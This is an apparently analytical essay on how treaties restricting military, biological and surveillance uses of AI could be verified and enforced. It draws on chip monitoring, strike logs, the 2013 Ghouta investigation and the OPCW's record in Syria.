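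Both systems are better at confirming what a government has declared than at finding what it has hidden. They also depend on tracking physical ingredients, such as the plutonium or enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs. AI misuse has no ingredient that is as rare or as easy to measure. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that efforts to detect it have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

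### Test records and strike logs for weapons

An inspector who opens a drone can see its camera, processor and radio, but a single software setting may determine whether the drone waits for a pilot to choose the target. An army could show inspectors a thousand drones with the lawful setting and load different software that evening. Inspectors could seal the drones' memory, but then the army could not update the software to cope with new jamming.

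*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested looking for a bottleneck in manufacturing autonomous weapons, but noted that nobody knew what hardware checks would look like. Such a bottleneck seems unlikely, given that Russia's V2U drone uses a $249 computer.

Test records are one substitute. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), an American directive requires a legal review and realistic tests before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time its commander intended, stop, or get further instructions. A treaty body could ask members for the test records, which would show what the software had learned to recognise and what it did when it lost its radio link. An army would be reluctant to hand them over, because an enemy could use the details to defeat the weapon.

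Strike logs would reveal less until someone made an accusation. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of these logs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013).

1. For each attack, the army records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and what the weapon hit.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The army sends only the hash to the treaty body.
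3. If another state alleges a violation, the army hands over the record of that attack.
4. The treaty body computes the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

The hash cannot show that the record was true when it was made, or that the army logged every attack. A drone flying without a radio link sends nothing back, so the log could cover only its settings at launch. Logs would therefore be much more useful for clearing an honest army than for exposing a dishonest one. Wreckage may be better evidence of cheating. Ukrainian officials say they read the code of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia and learned from it how the drone worked.

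### The Secretary-General's mechanism and decoy orders for biology

The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would not work in a biology laboratory because microbes multiply. A scientist could take a speck from a lawful sample, leave the declared stock unchanged and grow a dangerous quantity within days, using a small laboratory that could make vaccines for the rest of the year.

Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors and calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The UN has used this mechanism three times, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, and all three investigations concerned chemical weapons.

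The Syrian case shows how slow the mechanism can be. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced the investigation on 21 March 2013, but the Syrian government did not agree to admit the team until 14 August. A week later, a far larger attack hit Ghouta, near Damascus. Snipers fired on the team's convoy, but the team still collected samples and reported within a month that the nerve agent sarin had been used, though its mandate did not allow it to identify who was responsible.

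A delay of five months could ruin a biological investigation, which must first establish that an outbreak was not natural. More than 60 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It took until 1994 for Matthew Meselson and colleagues to publish data showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Middle powers could pay for standing teams and promise in advance to admit them within days. This would improve investigations of attacks, but the mechanism would still have no authority over a secret laboratory if no attack had occurred.

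Rules for suppliers are much easier to check, because a regulator can pose as a customer. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. Regulators could repeat such tests every year and ask chatbots forbidden questions through ordinary accounts. They would not need a foreign government's permission, though they could punish only companies that operate or sell in the coalition's countries.

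### Courts, auditors and leaks for surveillance

Mass surveillance may be harder to detect than an illegal drone strike, which leaves wreckage, or a pathogen attack, which leaves patients. The people being watched may see no evidence of it, and the government that runs it also controls the records.

Courts can order a government to disclose those records, but somebody first has to bring a case. In February 2013, four months before Edward Snowden's leaks began, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by Amnesty International and others because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge secret surveillance without proving that it affected them, and a treaty could adopt the same rule.

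Auditors with security clearance can inspect a programme without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had unlawfully held people's data for several years. Official inspectors had already examined this failing before the ruling. But auditors' independence depends on the government. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the American privacy oversight board, leaving it without a quorum.

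Leaks and outside investigations may be the only check on a state without independent courts. In 2019 Human Rights Watch obtained a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. A coalition could offer asylum to officials who expose illegal programmes, though European governments that had complained about American spying did not take in Edward Snowden, who settled in Russia.

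### What chips can reveal

Monitoring the chips used to train large models could verify compliance with rules on training. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because training needs so many expensive, specialised chips. Several research papers since 2024 propose ways to do it.

| Method | What it could verify | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chip factories and tracking chips | How many new chips exist and who has them | Could begin soon with the manufacturers' cooperation | Chips already sold or smuggled |
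| Infrared satellite images and visits to suspect sites | Large hidden data centres | The satellites exist; inspectors would need a right of entry | Computing spread over many ordinary buildings |
| Cameras and seals in data centres | Whether anyone has moved, swapped or altered chips | Ordinary technology, if the owner consents | What the chips are computing |
| Activity logs | The amount of computing, and perhaps whether chips are training a model or running one | Not yet reliable enough between rivals | The purpose of the work |
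| Tamper-resistant reporting from the chip itself | Location and type of use, with fewer visits | Under development | Older chips, and the purpose of the work |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says international inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals as the main precedent for inspecting hardware so closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a site against its declared design.

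On-chip reporting is the least mature of these methods. Scher and colleagues say that the coalition would still have to develop it, and that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until it did. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip is in, but customers have to choose to install it. No treaty seems to have used any of these methods by early December 2026.

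An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can estimate the largest model it could train. An H100 in normal use performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 10,000 would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. That is three times the level at which the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply by default. A site that big draws megawatts of power and would be hard to hide, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

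Scher and colleagues would, however, leave small clusters of 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the same rate, such a cluster would need about five years to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations, but only 18 days to pass the approval threshold of 10²². An army could easily train a drone's vision software on it.

Chip monitoring is even less useful for detecting what people do with a finished model. A log might show that a chip ran a language model for two seconds, but the entry would look much the same whether the user had asked about a vaccine or a weapon. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read everyone's questions, which would itself be mass surveillance. They could instead test whether a company's filters work.

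### Three invented allegations

In each of the cases below, a treaty bans the harm and the accused government has joined it.

| Step | Drones kill 11 people at a bus station | An outbreak of plague kills 40 people | A ministry tracks every face in its capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Survivors film the drones, and monitors detect no radio link | Doctors find a strain that resists the usual drugs | An engineer leaks the system's manual |
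| Proving | Wreckage shows that the software could select people. The army says a pilot chose the target before launch and produces a log that supports this. The case stops here | A UN team finds genetic changes that are very unlikely to be natural | A court obtains the database and confirms that it covers people whom nobody suspects |
| Attributing | The drones' serial numbers would have made this easy | Laboratories in six countries hold the parent strain, and nobody claims the attack. The case stops here | The ministry admits that it owns the system |
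| Imposing a cost | Not reached | Not reached | The government declares the system essential to national security and keeps it running. The case stops here |

The treaty's wording could change where some of these cases stall. If it required the army to prove human control, a log that recorded only the settings at launch might not be enough. A ban without a security exemption would give the court grounds to shut down the ministry's system. Better drafting would do little for the plague case. American investigators took almost seven years to settle on a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, even though American laboratories knew the strain well. He died before prosecutors could charge him.

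### Syria: proof without full compliance

After the Ghouta attack, which killed an estimated 1,400 people, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

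Inspectors soon had evidence that the declaration was incomplete. Samples from a military site that Syria had not declared contained traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX. Inspectors raised 26 problems with the declaration and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two sulphur mustard attacks. Russia rejected the findings against its ally and used its veto to end the team's work, as the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* recounts. Security Council Report's *The Security Council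 Veto* lists the votes on these and related drafts.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For, against, abstaining | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions over chemical attacks | 9, 3, 3 | Russia, China |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemned the Khan Sheikhoun attack and demanded access for investigators | 10, 2, 3 | Russia |
| 24 October 2017 | Extended the joint team's mandate by a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
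| 16 November 2017 | Extended it by a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Extended it by 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Created a new investigating body for a year | 12, 2, 1 | Russia |

Other governments got around the veto in June 2018, when the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself attribute attacks in Syria. By January 2026 its team had identified those responsible for seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. An AI treaty could give its own members the same power from the start.

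Punishing Syria proved harder. American missiles hit a Syrian air base two days after the Khan Sheikhoun attack, but a year later chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma. The United States, Britain and France then bombed three more sites. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. The following April, members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia and China voted against. The OPCW had never punished a member this way before, Newsday reported.

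President Bashar al-Assad still did not open up his programme, and inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*), and in August the new government destroyed 42 unfilled bombs under OPCW supervision.

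Much remains unknown even with a cooperative government. The OPCW suspects more than 100 additional sites and had visited just over 20 by May. At one of them, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. Israeli air strikes may have destroyed evidence along with weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he never expected to have a completely accurate declaration. In early November inspectors identified more suspected weapons equipment, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

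The inspections still achieved a lot by removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country in the middle of a civil war. But they exposed the gaps in Assad's declaration without forcing him to fill them. Syria also said in 2012 that it had biological warfare materials, but the BWC had no inspectors to send, and the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* says little is known about the extent of those materials.

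### Which penalties a coalition could use

National courts can prosecute company directors and officials without a vote at the UN. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals in the 1980s that it turned into mustard gas. Courts have more trouble prosecuting serving rulers. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled an arrest warrant for Assad because he had still been president when judges issued it. Syria itself could bring suspects to court only after Assad's government had fallen. By October 2026, 18 suspects were facing a special court there, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

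A coalition can also block exports as soon as its members agree, but their companies may not comply. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian firms of shipping isopropanol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin, without the required licences. Some of it had gone to Syria. Blocking exports works best when the violator needs something that only members sell, which is rarely true of cameras or drone computers.

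Sanctions on individuals are more precise. The EU created a sanctions list for chemical weapons in 2018 and put nine Russians and Syrians on it the following January, freezing their European assets and barring them from entry. Every EU government has to agree to each name, so one friendly government can protect a suspect. Sanctions also hurt a manufacturer with European customers much more than they hurt a general who never travels.

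Expelling a violator from the treaty would probably be a mistake, because it would release the state from its duties and end the inspectors' right to enter. The OPCW instead suspended Syria's voting rights and kept all of Syria's obligations in force. The suspension did not change Assad's conduct, but it gave the new government something to regain by cooperating.

The Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, which no coalition can do. But the United States, Russia and China each have a veto, and Russia has used its veto to protect an ally. The Council is therefore a realistic threat only to a state that none of the five permanent members wants to defend. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto. The debate can embarrass the state that cast the veto, but the Assembly cannot impose binding sanctions.

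### Whether weak verification is enough

Critics say a treaty without good verification restrains only honest states, and the Soviet Union's secret biological programme is their best example. How much this matters depends on what the treaty bans. If another state breaks a ban on mass surveillance, that gives a government no reason to resume tracking its own people, and few states would want to answer a biological attack in kind. But an army that gave up autonomous drones could lose a battle to one that secretly kept them. Verification therefore matters most for autonomous weapons, where it is also especially difficult.

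Supporters reply that a treaty mainly changes the conduct of members that have no plan to cheat. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectorate and relies on members' annual reports about themselves, yet many members destroyed their stockpiles. Once a ban becomes national law, procurement officers, military lawyers and export officials have to apply it, and an engineer has legal grounds to refuse to build a banned system. A government can also audit its own companies without another state's permission. This is a strong argument for rules on DNA suppliers and surveillance exports, which members can enforce themselves.

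Accusations are less convincing when members make them against each other. In 2025 Thailand said its soldiers had stepped on mines newly laid by Cambodia, and Cambodia denied laying them. Both countries belong to the landmine treaty, but the treaty had no inspectors ready to examine the border. Weak verification also leaves an innocent state unable to clear its name, as Ukraine found when Russia accused it of developing biological weapons in 2022.
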